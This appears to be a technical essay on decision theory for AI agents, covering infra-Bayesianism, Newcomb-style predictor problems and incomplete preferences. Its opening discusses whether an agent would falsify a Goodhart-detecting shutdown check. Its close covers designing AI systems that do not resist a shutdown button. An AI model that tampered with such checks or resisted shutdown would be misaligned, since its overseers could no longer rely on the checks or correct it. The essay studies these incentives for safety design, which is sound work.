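In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), Gillen proposes checking a finished plan instead of bounding the error beforehand. The designers describe the goal in many overlapping ways but let the agent plan with only some of the descriptions. If the plan fails the others, the agent shuts down. For example, an agent asked for coffee might discover that its plan would be very noisy. Gillen argues that this agent is reflectively stable because it needs the result of the check to know what to do next, so it has no more reason to falsify the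 check than a patient has to falsify a medical test.

A commenter there replied that the patient wants the truth because it serves the patient's goals, and that we can't assume the same of an agent whose goals may be wrong. If an agent with complete and transitive preferences prefers one plan to another, it can't be indifferent between shutting down and each of the two plans, so it may want to change the chance that one of them passes the test. Gillen answered that an agent can prefer one result and still leave the test alone if its designers build its goal so that the information is worth having. The worst-case rule also gives complete preferences, so a worst-case agent has the same incentive unless tampering does badly under some utility function in its set.

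### What counts as stable

The commenter on Appel's post also denied that dynamic consistency has much to do with reflective stability. The commenter and the reader who replied disagreed partly because they defined reflective stability differently. For the commenter, an agent is reflectively stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets around its own safeguards against optimizing a flawed goal, such as a plan to build a maximizer that doesn't randomize. The reader meant an agent that wouldn't want to change its method of reasoning. A person with an addiction who wants the drug but wishes not to want it fails the reader's test.

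The commenter suggested that an agent using causal decision theory, which judges acts only by their effects, could be reflectively stable. The reader pointed out that such an agent would want to rewrite itself if it expected someone to predict its choices and reward it accordingly. The commenter conceded this and said the narrower definition was the intended one.

An agent can be stable by one definition and unstable by the other. Suppose a quantilizer installs a hard-coded copy of its plan to save computation, and the copy makes the same random draw. The safeguard survives, so the agent is stable by the commenter's definition, but it has replaced its method of reasoning. The agent whose designer wrongly set ε to 0.001 may have no reason, by its own standard, to change how it reasons. Yet if it samples from the top 1%, it builds an unrestrained optimizer one time in ten. Theorem 3 is more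 informative about the reader's kind of stability than the commenter's, which also depends on whether the set is right.

### When a later self knows better

Theorem 3 evaluates everything from the agent's initial standpoint. A reader of Appel and Kosoy's work on beliefs asked why, once a coin has landed heads, the earlier self who still cared about tails should be right and the present self wrong. Kosoy answered that one can ask the same about Bayes' rule, since prior beliefs are subjective too. She said that if the earlier self can enforce its opinion on later ones, it needs a dynamically consistent update. She added that this suits the theory of learning algorithms, where an algorithm's losses are measured from the standpoint of the prior.

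Kosoy also allowed for cases where an agent has reason to trust its later self's reasoning more than its own. Her example is an agent that can run computations and learn from the results. Its beliefs about the outside world, considered alone, change in ways that the usual update rule doesn't permit. The agent still shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change, because if it could, it should have changed them already. The usual rule applies again if the results of the computations are counted as evidence.

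The same choice arises for utilities. Suppose the executor can finish a long analysis of the will before it spends the money, and the analysis will support one reading or the other. If the executor leaves u1 and u2 unchanged, A is worth 0 under u2 even when the analysis supports the first reading. Following the analysis is then no better than following a coin toss. It scores 0.5 if the two results are equally likely, and 0.2 if one has probability 0.8.

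An executor that trusts the analysis would instead write its utility functions so that A is worth 1 if the analysis supports the first reading and 0 if it supports the second, with the values reversed for B. Following the analysis then scores 1 however likely each result is, so the executor would give up any amount of utility below 0.5 to wait for the analysis rather than toss a coin.

Theorem 3 applies to both executors, but it doesn't determine how far either should trust the analysis. Under the theorem, an unplanned change of mind also counts as a mistake. Suppose the executor didn't plan for the analysis and chose "A on heads, B on tails", but after tails its successor discovers that the second reading comes from a misprint, so it drops u2 and takes A. If the successor would do this whenever the coin landed tails, the result scores 0 by the executor's original standard, so an executor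 that foresaw the change would accept some loss to prevent it.

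## Predictors and the price of worst-case caution

Theorem 3 assumes that what an agent does after one history can't change the probability of reaching that history or the value of other histories. Predictors break this assumption because they can work out the agent's policy in advance and respond to it, so what the agent would do in a situation may determine whether it gets there. This is why an agent that uses causal decision theory may want to rewrite itself before it meets a predictor.

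### Newcomb's problem and the coin toss

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a very reliable predictor, usually called Omega, puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it predicts two-boxing.

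The agent's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking that one alone. The causal agent looks only at the effects of its acts and therefore takes both. Because Omega predicted this, the opaque box is empty and the agent leaves with $1,000.

Suppose the agent hears about the game a day before Omega makes its prediction, so its code is one of the causes of that prediction. The agent will get $1,000 if it leaves its code alone, but if it turns itself into a one-boxer, Omega will put $1,000,000 in the box. By causal decision theory, the rewrite is worth $999,000, so the causal agent is not reflectively stable. If Omega had made its prediction a week earlier, before the agent heard about the game, the rewrite would have no effect on the box, and the same agent would go on two-boxing.

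Counterfactual mugging is a related problem with a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying loses $100. Kosoy said on AXRP that agents following classical decision theories would commit beforehand to paying if they could, but the theories themselves give them no mechanism for keeping the commitment.

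The executor had a similar difficulty after its coin landed, but what it earned on tails didn't depend on what it did after heads. Here the value of the other branch depends on whether the agent pays, so the agent can't treat that value as fixed while it decides.

### Nirvana

An agent that chooses whole policies can solve both problems if its model gives the lottery that follows from each policy. One-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, so it one-boxes. But a learning agent's hypotheses usually describe an alternating sequence of the agent's actions and the observations it receives in response. Such a hypothesis can include the fact that Omega has made one of two predictions, with no probability assigned to either, but not that Omega knows the agent's policy.

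The worst-case rule goes wrong if we apply it directly to this hypothesis. In the worst case the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing gets nothing and two-boxing gets $1,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes, just like the causal agent.

Kosoy solved this by adding an imaginary outcome with very high utility, called Nirvana, which the agent reaches whenever it contradicts Omega's prediction.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
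|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong prediction can no longer be the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega will be right. Omega doesn't make mistakes, so the agent will never observe anything that conflicts with its belief in Nirvana. This works only because the agent plans for the worst case. An agent that averaged over Omega's possible predictions, weighted by probability, would try to reach Nirvana by doing whatever it thought Omega was less likely to have predicted.

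Kosoy at first considered the idea ad hoc. She and Appel then found that they could replace Nirvana with an empty set of possible outcomes after a contradicted prediction. The infimum over an empty set is infinite because no member bounds it from above. A worst-case agent therefore represents an impossible outcome as one with very high utility.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies this method to counterfactual mugging. We can restate its calculation with a utility of 0 for losing $100, 1 for gaining $10,000 and about 0.01 for no change. A contradicted prediction also gets a utility of 1.

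| | Omega predicted paying | Omega predicted refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Refuse on heads | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, the agent that pays contradicts the prediction on heads and gets nothing on tails, for an average of 0.505. A correct prediction gives it slightly less, 0.5, so the correct prediction is again the worst case, and the agent pays.

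The same essay covers XOR blackmail, where causal decision theory gives the right answer. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases, when there are no termites and the owner will pay, or when there are termites and the owner won't. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the world, recommends paying, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But an owner with a policy of paying gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $10,990 on average, while one with a policy of refusing loses $10,000 on average. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses. Evidential decision theory one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, so it and causal decision theory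 each get only one of these three problems right.

A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that such examples show only that infra-Bayesianism beats ordinary probability combined with causal decision theory, and asked why not combine ordinary probability with updateless decision theory instead. The objection seems right for a puzzle with known rules, because an agent that has one lottery for each policy and picks the best policy will give the same answers as an infra-Bayesian agent. The reply was that infra-Bayesianism's main advantage is in worlds that none of the agent's hypotheses describe exactly. Kosoy regards predictors as a special case of this. If Omega can simulate the agent, the agent generally can't also contain an exact model of Omega, so it needs a hypothesis that leaves Omega's prediction unspecified.

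### Mispredictions that the agent can't disprove

Nirvana works only if, when Omega predicts the agent wrongly, the agent has a real chance of entering a situation where its act will prove the prediction wrong. Appel and Kosoy treat this as a fairness condition on decision problems and connect it to a formal property they call pseudocausality. The agent always gets to act against a wrong prediction in Newcomb's problem, and has a 50% chance of doing so in counterfactual mugging. In XOR blackmail, if the blackmailer wrongly expects the owner to pay, the letter arrives 99% of the time and the owner can refuse.

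The required chance depends on the utility of Nirvana. If that utility is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, and the condition only rules out environments that punish an agent for what it would do in situations that never arise. If the utility is 1, the top of the ordinary scale, the chance must be substantial. Appel still prefers 1 because an agent usually spreads its belief over several hypotheses, and with an infinite utility, a single hypothesis that offers a slim chance of contradicting a prediction would outweigh all the others.

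Transparent Newcomb fails the condition. Both boxes are now transparent, and Omega puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw it full. Suppose the agent would do so, but Omega expects it to take both. Omega leaves the box empty, so the agent never sees it full and has no chance to prove Omega wrong. The worst case for every policy is therefore an empty box. This makes the agent indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing when the box is full, although the first policy actually earns $1,000,000 and the second $1,000.

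This agent also sees no gain in turning itself into a one-boxer, because in its model a one-boxer would do no better. It is stable only because its model misdescribes the problem. A causal agent that understood how Omega works, and heard about the game early enough, would turn itself into a one-boxer.

A small change makes the problem fair. Suppose Omega leaves the second box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The agent can then plan to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both on seeing the second box empty, Omega has to leave that box empty, and the agent proves Omega wrong by taking only that box. The worst case is now a correct prediction, so the second box is full and the agent leaves with $1,001,000.

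In Parfit's hitchhiker, the prediction has only a small chance of being disproved. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and takes them to the city only if she predicts that they will pay her on arrival. In Appel's version, she is right 99% of the time. Dying in the desert is worth 0, surviving and paying is worth 0.4, and surviving without paying is worth 0.5. If the hitchhiker scores each policy by the lottery it leads to, paying is worth 0.99 · 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing is worth 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.005, so the hitchhiker pays. Paying still ranks first after the hitchhiker reaches the city, because the branch that survival rules out, dying in the desert, was worth 0.

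Now let the hitchhiker use a hypothesis that leaves the driver's prediction open and gives Nirvana a utility of N.

| | Driver predicted payment | Driver predicted refusal | Worst case, N = 100 | Worst case, N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.396 | 0.01 · N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.99 · N | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With N = 100, the scores match the direct calculation. With N = 1, the hitchhiker still pays, but paying scores only 0.005 higher than refusing, instead of 0.391. After a wrong prediction, the hitchhiker would reach the city only 1% of the time, so Nirvana adds only 0.01 to the score. A small change to the problem can then lead to the wrong decision. If being ready to pay reduced utility by a further 0.006 in every outcome, the score for paying would fall to 0.004 and the hitchhiker would refuse, giving up a policy actually worth 0.39. If the driver were never wrong,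 the two policies would tie at 0 for any finite N.

In Appel's account, infra-Bayesianism can represent the hitchhiker problem, even with a perfect driver, by using a model that assigns a lottery to each policy. The difficulty comes from translating that model into one where the environment responds only to acts, the form for which people know how to build practical learning algorithms.

Noise can fix transparent Newcomb if the game is repeated. Suppose Omega accidentally fills the second box 1% of the time when it predicts two-boxing. If it keeps wrongly predicting that a one-boxer will two-box, it will eventually show the agent a full box, and the agent will contradict the prediction by taking only that box. The chance that this never happens is about 37% over 100 such rounds and 0.004% over 1,000. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems*, a single contradiction cancels the losses of the whole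 sequence, so for a long enough sequence the worst case is an Omega that is right in most rounds. One-boxing on a full box then becomes the best policy, and its average payoff approaches $1,000,000.

Kosoy suggested that the agent could supply the noise itself by occasionally acting at random, as learning systems often do to explore. The random acts carry a small penalty. She found the idea somewhat hacky and saw no deep justification for it.

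### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only stateless problems, in which the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and its actions don't change the choices it faces later.

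The program stores the agent's beliefs as a finite set of a-measures, which are the corners of an infradistribution. The full infradistribution is infinite, but only its corners can determine a worst case. The infra-Bayesian update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners, and the program only has to update the ones it already has. At each step, the agent computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list of candidates, some of which may be randomized, and follows the policy with the highest value.

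The designer can combine hypotheses in two ways. A classical mixture averages them using weights, while a Knightian mixture puts them in one set without weights, and the agent assumes the worst one. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty with no known odds. With a single a-measure, the agent has only one case to consider, and in four test problems it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian.

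In the implementation's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with some probability p. A predictor with accuracy a, between 0.5 and 1, reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The agent's expected reward is ten times that probability, plus 1 − p for the transparent box, which simplifies to

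11 − 10a + p(20a − 11).

The reward rises with p when the accuracy a is above 0.55, so the agent should always one-box above that threshold and always two-box below it. The program did this consistently. With the traditional payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold would be only 0.5005.

The worst-case rule doesn't affect this result. The agent starts with the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues say that it has nothing to learn. Each policy leads to one known lottery, so its worst case is its expected reward, and an agent that compared whole policies and maximized one utility function would make the same choice. The program beats causal decision theory here because it lets the prediction depend on the policy. It also doesn't need Nirvana, since it never has to treat the prediction as unknown.

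### When caution pays

The worst-case rule does matter in the other experiments, which use bandits, problems where the agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms that pay out at random. In one of them, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step, even in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, no matter how well arm 1 has been paying. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per pull than arm 1 would have paid, when arm 1 pays at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4. An agent that always pulled arm 1 could average 0.5 less than arm 2 would have paid. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose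 arm 2.

The trap bandit is more informative because the agent can learn from it. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe, with no trap, or risky, in which case the arm that gives rewards more often also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives rewards more often, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The table shows results for greedy Bayesian agents, which always pull the arm that currently looks best. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

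| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the trap goes off 1% of the time. Each pull of the trapped arm then loses 10 on average and gains 0.4 from more frequent payouts, for a net loss of 9.6. The Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps pulling that arm until it hits a catastrophe and learns that the world is risky, which typically takes more than sixty pulls. Thompson sampling, where the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it, barely helped. With the wrong prior, the catastrophe rate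 was still 0.645 and the median regret 595.2.

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than the Bayesian with the right prior, so its advantage over a Bayesian depends on how wrong that Bayesian's prior is. Once a Bayesian knows which arm gives a reward more often, pulling that arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so it should avoid the arm whenever it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. A Bayesian that began with even odds would also have been cautious. The experiment shows that the worst-case rule protects an agent whose designer would otherwise have mistakenly put that chance below 4%.

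### Why the agent accepts the loss

In mostly safe worlds the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian with the right prior. It loses 0.4 on nearly every pull because it avoids an arm that is usually harmless. The lower-reward arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so an agent that pulls only that arm learns nothing about which world it is in, however many times it pulls.

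Suppose this agent could replace itself with a successor that always pulled the arm with the higher reward. The successor would get 0.7 per pull in a safe world but −9.3 in a risky one, so the agent scores it at −9.3. The agent scores itself at 0.3, which it gets in either world, so by its own standard the replacement would be much worse. It ignores the 0.4 per pull that it gives up in a safe world, because a safe world isn't the worst case.

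An outsider who knows that 99% of worlds are safe would disagree. They would expect the bold successor to earn 0.99 · 0.7 − 0.01 · 9.3 = 0.6 per pull and the cautious agent only 0.3, so over 100 pulls they would give up as much as 30 to have the agent replaced.

The agent wouldn't even pay for a perfectly reliable test of whether the world is safe. It judges the purchase by the case where the test finds a trap, and in that case it would still earn 0.3 per pull but would have paid for the test. It would be indifferent to a free test. The outsider would pay almost 40 for the test, because in 99 worlds out of 100 it would let the agent earn an extra 0.4 on every pull.

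None of the experiments by Aryal and colleagues let an agent modify itself, so they provide no direct evidence about whether infra-Bayesian agents are reflectively stable. A direct test would need at least two stages, one where the agent chooses its successor and one where the successor acts. The implementation can't yet run such a test, because it handles only problems in which one choice has no effect on the next.

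## Keeping a set of utilities without the worst-case rule

An agent can have a set of utility functions without judging lotteries by the worst of them. Under the unanimity rule, it rates lottery X at least as highly as lottery Y when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's under every function in the set. It strictly prefers X if X's expected utility is also higher under at least one function. If each lottery has a higher expected utility than the other under some function, the agent leaves the pair unranked.

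Suppose the executor follows this rule. A is worth 1 and 0 on the two readings of the will, B is worth 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.4 on both, so the executor can't rank any of the three against another. But it prefers a fair coin toss between A and B to C, because the toss is worth 0.5 on both readings. It can't rank the toss against A, which is better under u1 and worse under u2.

Leaving two options unranked differs from rating them equal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), calls a missing comparison a preferential gap and tests for it by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. The executor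 has a preferential gap between A and C, because A stays unranked against C even when 0.01 is added to it on both readings.

### Dropping completeness instead of independence

The unanimity agent satisfies the independence axiom, which the worst-case agent violates, but unlike the worst-case agent it leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked. It satisfies independence because mixing X and Y each with a third lottery, in the same proportion, shrinks the difference between their expected utilities by the same factor under every function. Whichever was better under a given function is therefore still better under it.

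Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the converse in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). When the options form a compact metric space, any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness follow the unanimity rule for some set of utility functions.

We can see why when there are finitely many options. A move from Y to X raises some probabilities and lowers others. Independence implies that whether the move is an improvement depends only on the proportions of these changes, not on the starting point or the size of the move. By transitivity, combining two improvements gives another improvement. The improving moves therefore form a convex cone, and continuity makes it closed. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin, and each half-space corresponds to a utility function whose expected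 value no improving move lowers.

Dubra and colleagues also show that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, although different sets can give the same ranking. For example, multiplying u1 by ten or adding a constant to it changes none of the unanimous comparisons. The worst-case rule, by contrast, requires utility functions with comparable scales.

Probabilities may be unclear as well as utilities. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops the completeness axiom from a standard theory that derives the two together. The result is a convex set of expected utility functions in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. At least one member of the set separates into a probability distribution and a utility function, but a set made up only of such pairs requires a stronger axiom.

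### Evidence and the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley proposed the unanimity rule for beliefs in 1986. His agent has one utility function and a credal set, and prefers one plan to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. This rule can leave options unranked, and the agent still has to do something, so Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent keeps its status quo unless a preferred alternative becomes available.

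This agent can update each distribution separately without coming to prefer a different plan. In the urn game where yellow pays 1, the black plan wins with probability 2/3 and the red plan with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability of black. The black plan is better when p is above 1/3 and the red plan is better when p is below it, so the agent can't rank them. After it learns that the ball is not yellow, it still can't rank the bets, because black is more likely than red exactly when p is above 1/3. The two plans pay the same on yellow, so under each distribution, learning that the ball is not yellow only rescales the difference between their expected payoffs.

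Bastianello and colleagues recount the general result that updating each of a Bewley agent's beliefs separately is equivalent to being dynamically consistent and ignoring what can no longer happen. Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, prove that no other update rule guarantees dynamic consistency for such agents. The reversal in the urn therefore comes from taking a new worst case after the news, not from separate updating alone. A unanimity agent can accept Hammond's condition that only what can still happen matters, because it rejects a different premise, completeness.

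Dynamic consistency in this sense doesn't protect the agent completely, because one whole plan can be better than another under every distribution even when the distributions disagree about the plans' parts. In the rain-forecast example, always predicting rain is better under every distribution than always tossing a coin. But after either reading of the dial, dilation leaves the agent unable to rank the two options. If it chooses arbitrarily, it may toss the coin after both readings, and so carry out the plan that was worse under every distribution at the start.

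Inertia prevents this loss if the agent's status quo is its original plan. Beissner and Zierhut study traders who can buy and sell claims on every future contingency from the start, so each trader begins with a complete plan. They show that no update rule consistent with Bayes' law prevents both dynamic inconsistency and dilation for every credal set. But if the traders update each distribution separately and keep their plans unless they find something better, the market outcome is still efficient. Beissner and Zierhut acknowledge that inertia is controversial, partly because it has no axiomatic foundation.

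### The gain from committing in advance

Inertia protects the agent less well when its status quo is an object instead of a plan. Suppose the executor holds C, and a fair coin decides which swap it is offered. On heads it may swap C for A, and on tails it may swap C for B. It can't rank A or B against C, so it refuses either offer and ends up with 0.4 under each utility function in its set. If it had committed before the toss to accepting whichever offer came, its expected utility would have been higher under every function, at 0.5.

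In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell build a general argument on gains of this kind. Wentworth had earlier argued that a committee whose members each hold a veto could have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. He and Lorell argue that such a committee will sign contracts that complete its preferences, and that a single agent with incomplete preferences will complete them by making commitments or modifying itself.

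In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. They agree that cheese is worst and sausage best, but they value the other toppings differently:

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, each can promise to drop his veto. But if offers to swap from anchovy to pepperoni are much more common than offers to swap from mushroom to anchovy, David loses more than he gains. To fix this, they can make each promise take effect only with some probability, chosen so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same. Together, the promises then only move probability from mushroom to pepperoni.

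The executor needs the same trick if its coin is biased, say with a 0.8 probability of heads. Accepting every offer is then worth 0.8 under u1 but only 0.2 under u2, so it isn't a unanimous improvement on C. If the executor always accepts B but accepts A only one time in four, it ends up with A and B with probability 0.2 each and C with probability 0.6, which is worth 0.44 under both functions. Any acceptance rate for A between 1/6 and 3/8 also beats keeping C under both functions, but raising the rate within that range increases the expected value of u1 and reduces that of u2, so the unanimity rule doesn't determine which rate to use.

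Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. They argue that an agent with such preferences can always gain by filling in the missing rankings at random in the right proportions, and that preferences without this pattern fit a utility function. They conclude that only utility maximizers are stable once agents can make commitments.

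They present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The agent in their model is shortsighted when it trades but farsighted when it signs the contract. If the parties disagree about which offers are likely, they may find no contract that both want. If the value of holding an option changes over time, the agent may also have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed set of preferences.

### Refusing the premises

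One can resist the argument by denying that the executor must prefer the coin to C. However the coin lands, the executor won't prefer the result to C. Under a principle called Statewise Maximality, an agent need not prefer one gamble to another if, however things turn out, it won't prefer the first gamble's outcome to the second's.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues against this principle in cases like this one. The executor has "B on heads, A on tails" and could exchange it for "A on heads, B on tails" with a bonus of 0.01 on both readings. Whichever way the coin lands, the two results are unranked. But the new gamble gives the same chances of slightly better outcomes, so it seems odd not to prefer it. This argument doesn't fully settle the executor's original choice, because neither A nor B is an improved version of C. Preferring the coin there depends on the judgement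 that C is worth only 0.4 on each reading.

Thornley addresses a related argument for completeness, a money pump suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a money pump, a series of trades leaves the agent with less than it could have had. Suppose the executor holds A and may swap it for C, then swap C for A minus a fee of 0.01. It can't rank C against either version of A, so it might make both swaps and lose the fee. Johan Gustafsson, who discusses this money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), holds that rationality requires completeness.

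Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up A, the executor can keep C but can't take A minus the fee. Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the available trades and its own later choices. If the policy ever required an option worse than the one it forbade, transitivity would make both worse than something the agent had turned down. An agent that foresaw this would have avoided the situation by choosing differently earlier.

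The money pump therefore works only on an agent that disregards the options it has turned down. Thornley also points out that the theorems people cite to show that a competent agent must maximize expected utility don't show this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, takes completeness as an axiom and doesn't involve exploitation.

Thornley's policy doesn't secure the executor's gain from the coin if the executor applies it only to the final options. If the executor refuses A on heads or B on tails, it keeps C, which isn't worse than either. It has to apply the policy to whole plans, as Sami Petersen's agent does in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). That agent considers the plans still open to it and discards any that is worse than another, along with any it rates equal to a discarded one. It then discards any remaining plan that it previously rated below another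 remaining plan. It may follow any plan that is left.

With a fair coin, the executor has four plans:

| Plan | Under u1 | Under u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take A on heads and B on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take A on heads, keep C on tails | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Keep C on heads, take B on tails | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Keep C either way | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Only "keep C either way" is worse than another plan, so the executor discards it and may follow any of the others. It then has to keep to the plan it picked. If it picked again after the toss, it could keep C on heads, as in the third plan, and on tails, as in the second, which amounts to the plan it discarded. Keeping to a plan is easy for this executor because it never has to act against a preference. After heads it has no ranking of A and C, so the plan only settles a choice that its preferences leave open.

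Petersen proves that agents using this rule can't be forced into a sure loss and never pass up a sure gain. Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't apply to them because it assumes that an agent never swaps one option for another when it can't rank the two. If the agent may accept such swaps as part of a plan, it can get the benefit of the contract without adding any preferences.

### One plan or a whole ranking

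The executor can secure 0.5 under both functions either by adopting the plan "accept whichever offer comes" or by ranking A and B equally, above C, as the average of u1 and u2 does. If someone later offers A in exchange for C with no coin involved, an executor that adopted only the plan can still refuse, but one that adopted the ranking accepts, which reduces the value under u2 from 0.4 to 0. The gain from the coin is therefore a reason to adopt the plan, but not by itself a reason to adopt the ranking.

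This distinction holds even for an agent that plans its entire future at once. By Wald's reasoning, whichever plan it follows generally maximizes some weighted average of the functions. If the executor takes A on heads and keeps C on tails, for example, an average that gives u1 a weight of at least 0.6 explains both choices. But the executor picked that plan arbitrarily and could pick one with different weights if it faced the problem again, so the collapse is only in its behaviour on one problem.

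Petersen studies whether such an agent's preferences become complete as it makes more choices. This can happen to a limited extent when options appear that the agent hadn't considered. Suppose the executor gives up A for C, and only then learns that it can swap C for A minus a fee. It must now keep C, as if it preferred C to A minus the fee, although it would have no such preference in a fresh choice. Petersen proves that the agent's preferences become no more complete if no new options appear, and that some gaps in them always remain even if new options do appear. These results cover the options the agent may choose, so an observer who sees only its actual choices may not be able to detect the gaps.

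### How the worst-case agent differs

The worst-case agent ranks every lottery and already prefers the coin to C. Its preferences have no gaps to fill, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't apply to it.

Their conclusion also allows for such an agent. Their proof sorts the options into groups and numbers the groups from worst to best. Any agent that chooses from the highest-numbered group it can counts as a utility maximizer. An infrafunction's scores order lotteries the same way. These scores aren't expected utilities, because they violate independence, and the argument about filling gaps doesn't restore that axiom.

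A unanimity agent under pressure to complete its preferences could do so by adopting the worst-case rule. Bastianello and colleagues cite a theorem by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler that covers this step for sets of beliefs. Suppose an agent has a complete ranking. Then it follows the worst-case rule, with the same credal set and utility function, exactly when it respects every unanimous comparison and prefers a certain outcome to any uncertain plan that isn't unanimously at least as good. In the executor's problem, C corresponds to the certain outcome because it has the same value on both readings. The executor can't rank A against C unanimously, so by default it takes C.

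But a complete ranking isn't enough to secure the gain. If the worst-case executor scores each offer from scratch, it refuses both, so it too would gain 0.1 by committing in advance. With Appel's update, it accepts whichever offer comes, as planned, without having to adopt a single utility function or prefer A to C on other occasions.

The worst-case agent has to remember how well its plan would have done in other branches, while a unanimity agent needs to remember only which plan it is following or what it has turned down. Under each utility function, the other branches add the same value to every option the unanimity agent is now considering, so they can't change whether all the functions prefer one option to another.

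The worst-case agent can also miss improvements that don't affect the worst case. An option worth 0.4 under u1 and 5 under u2 has the same worst case as C, so the agent ranks them equally, although the option is far better than C under u2 and no worse under u1. A unanimity agent would prefer it to C. The worst-case agent can avoid the mistake by using unanimity to break ties.

A worst-case agent can't recover preference gaps, which are pairs of options that an agent neither ranks nor rates exactly equal. Some designers want these gaps. Thornley has proposed using them to build AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button, since a system that can't rank being shut down against continuing need not have a reason to influence the button. A worst-case agent either ranks the two outcomes or rates them exactly equal, and a small bonus breaks an exact tie. In the executor example,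 it would give up almost 0.4 under both functions to stop someone replacing C with A, while the unanimity executor has no preference for C that would lead it to give up anything.
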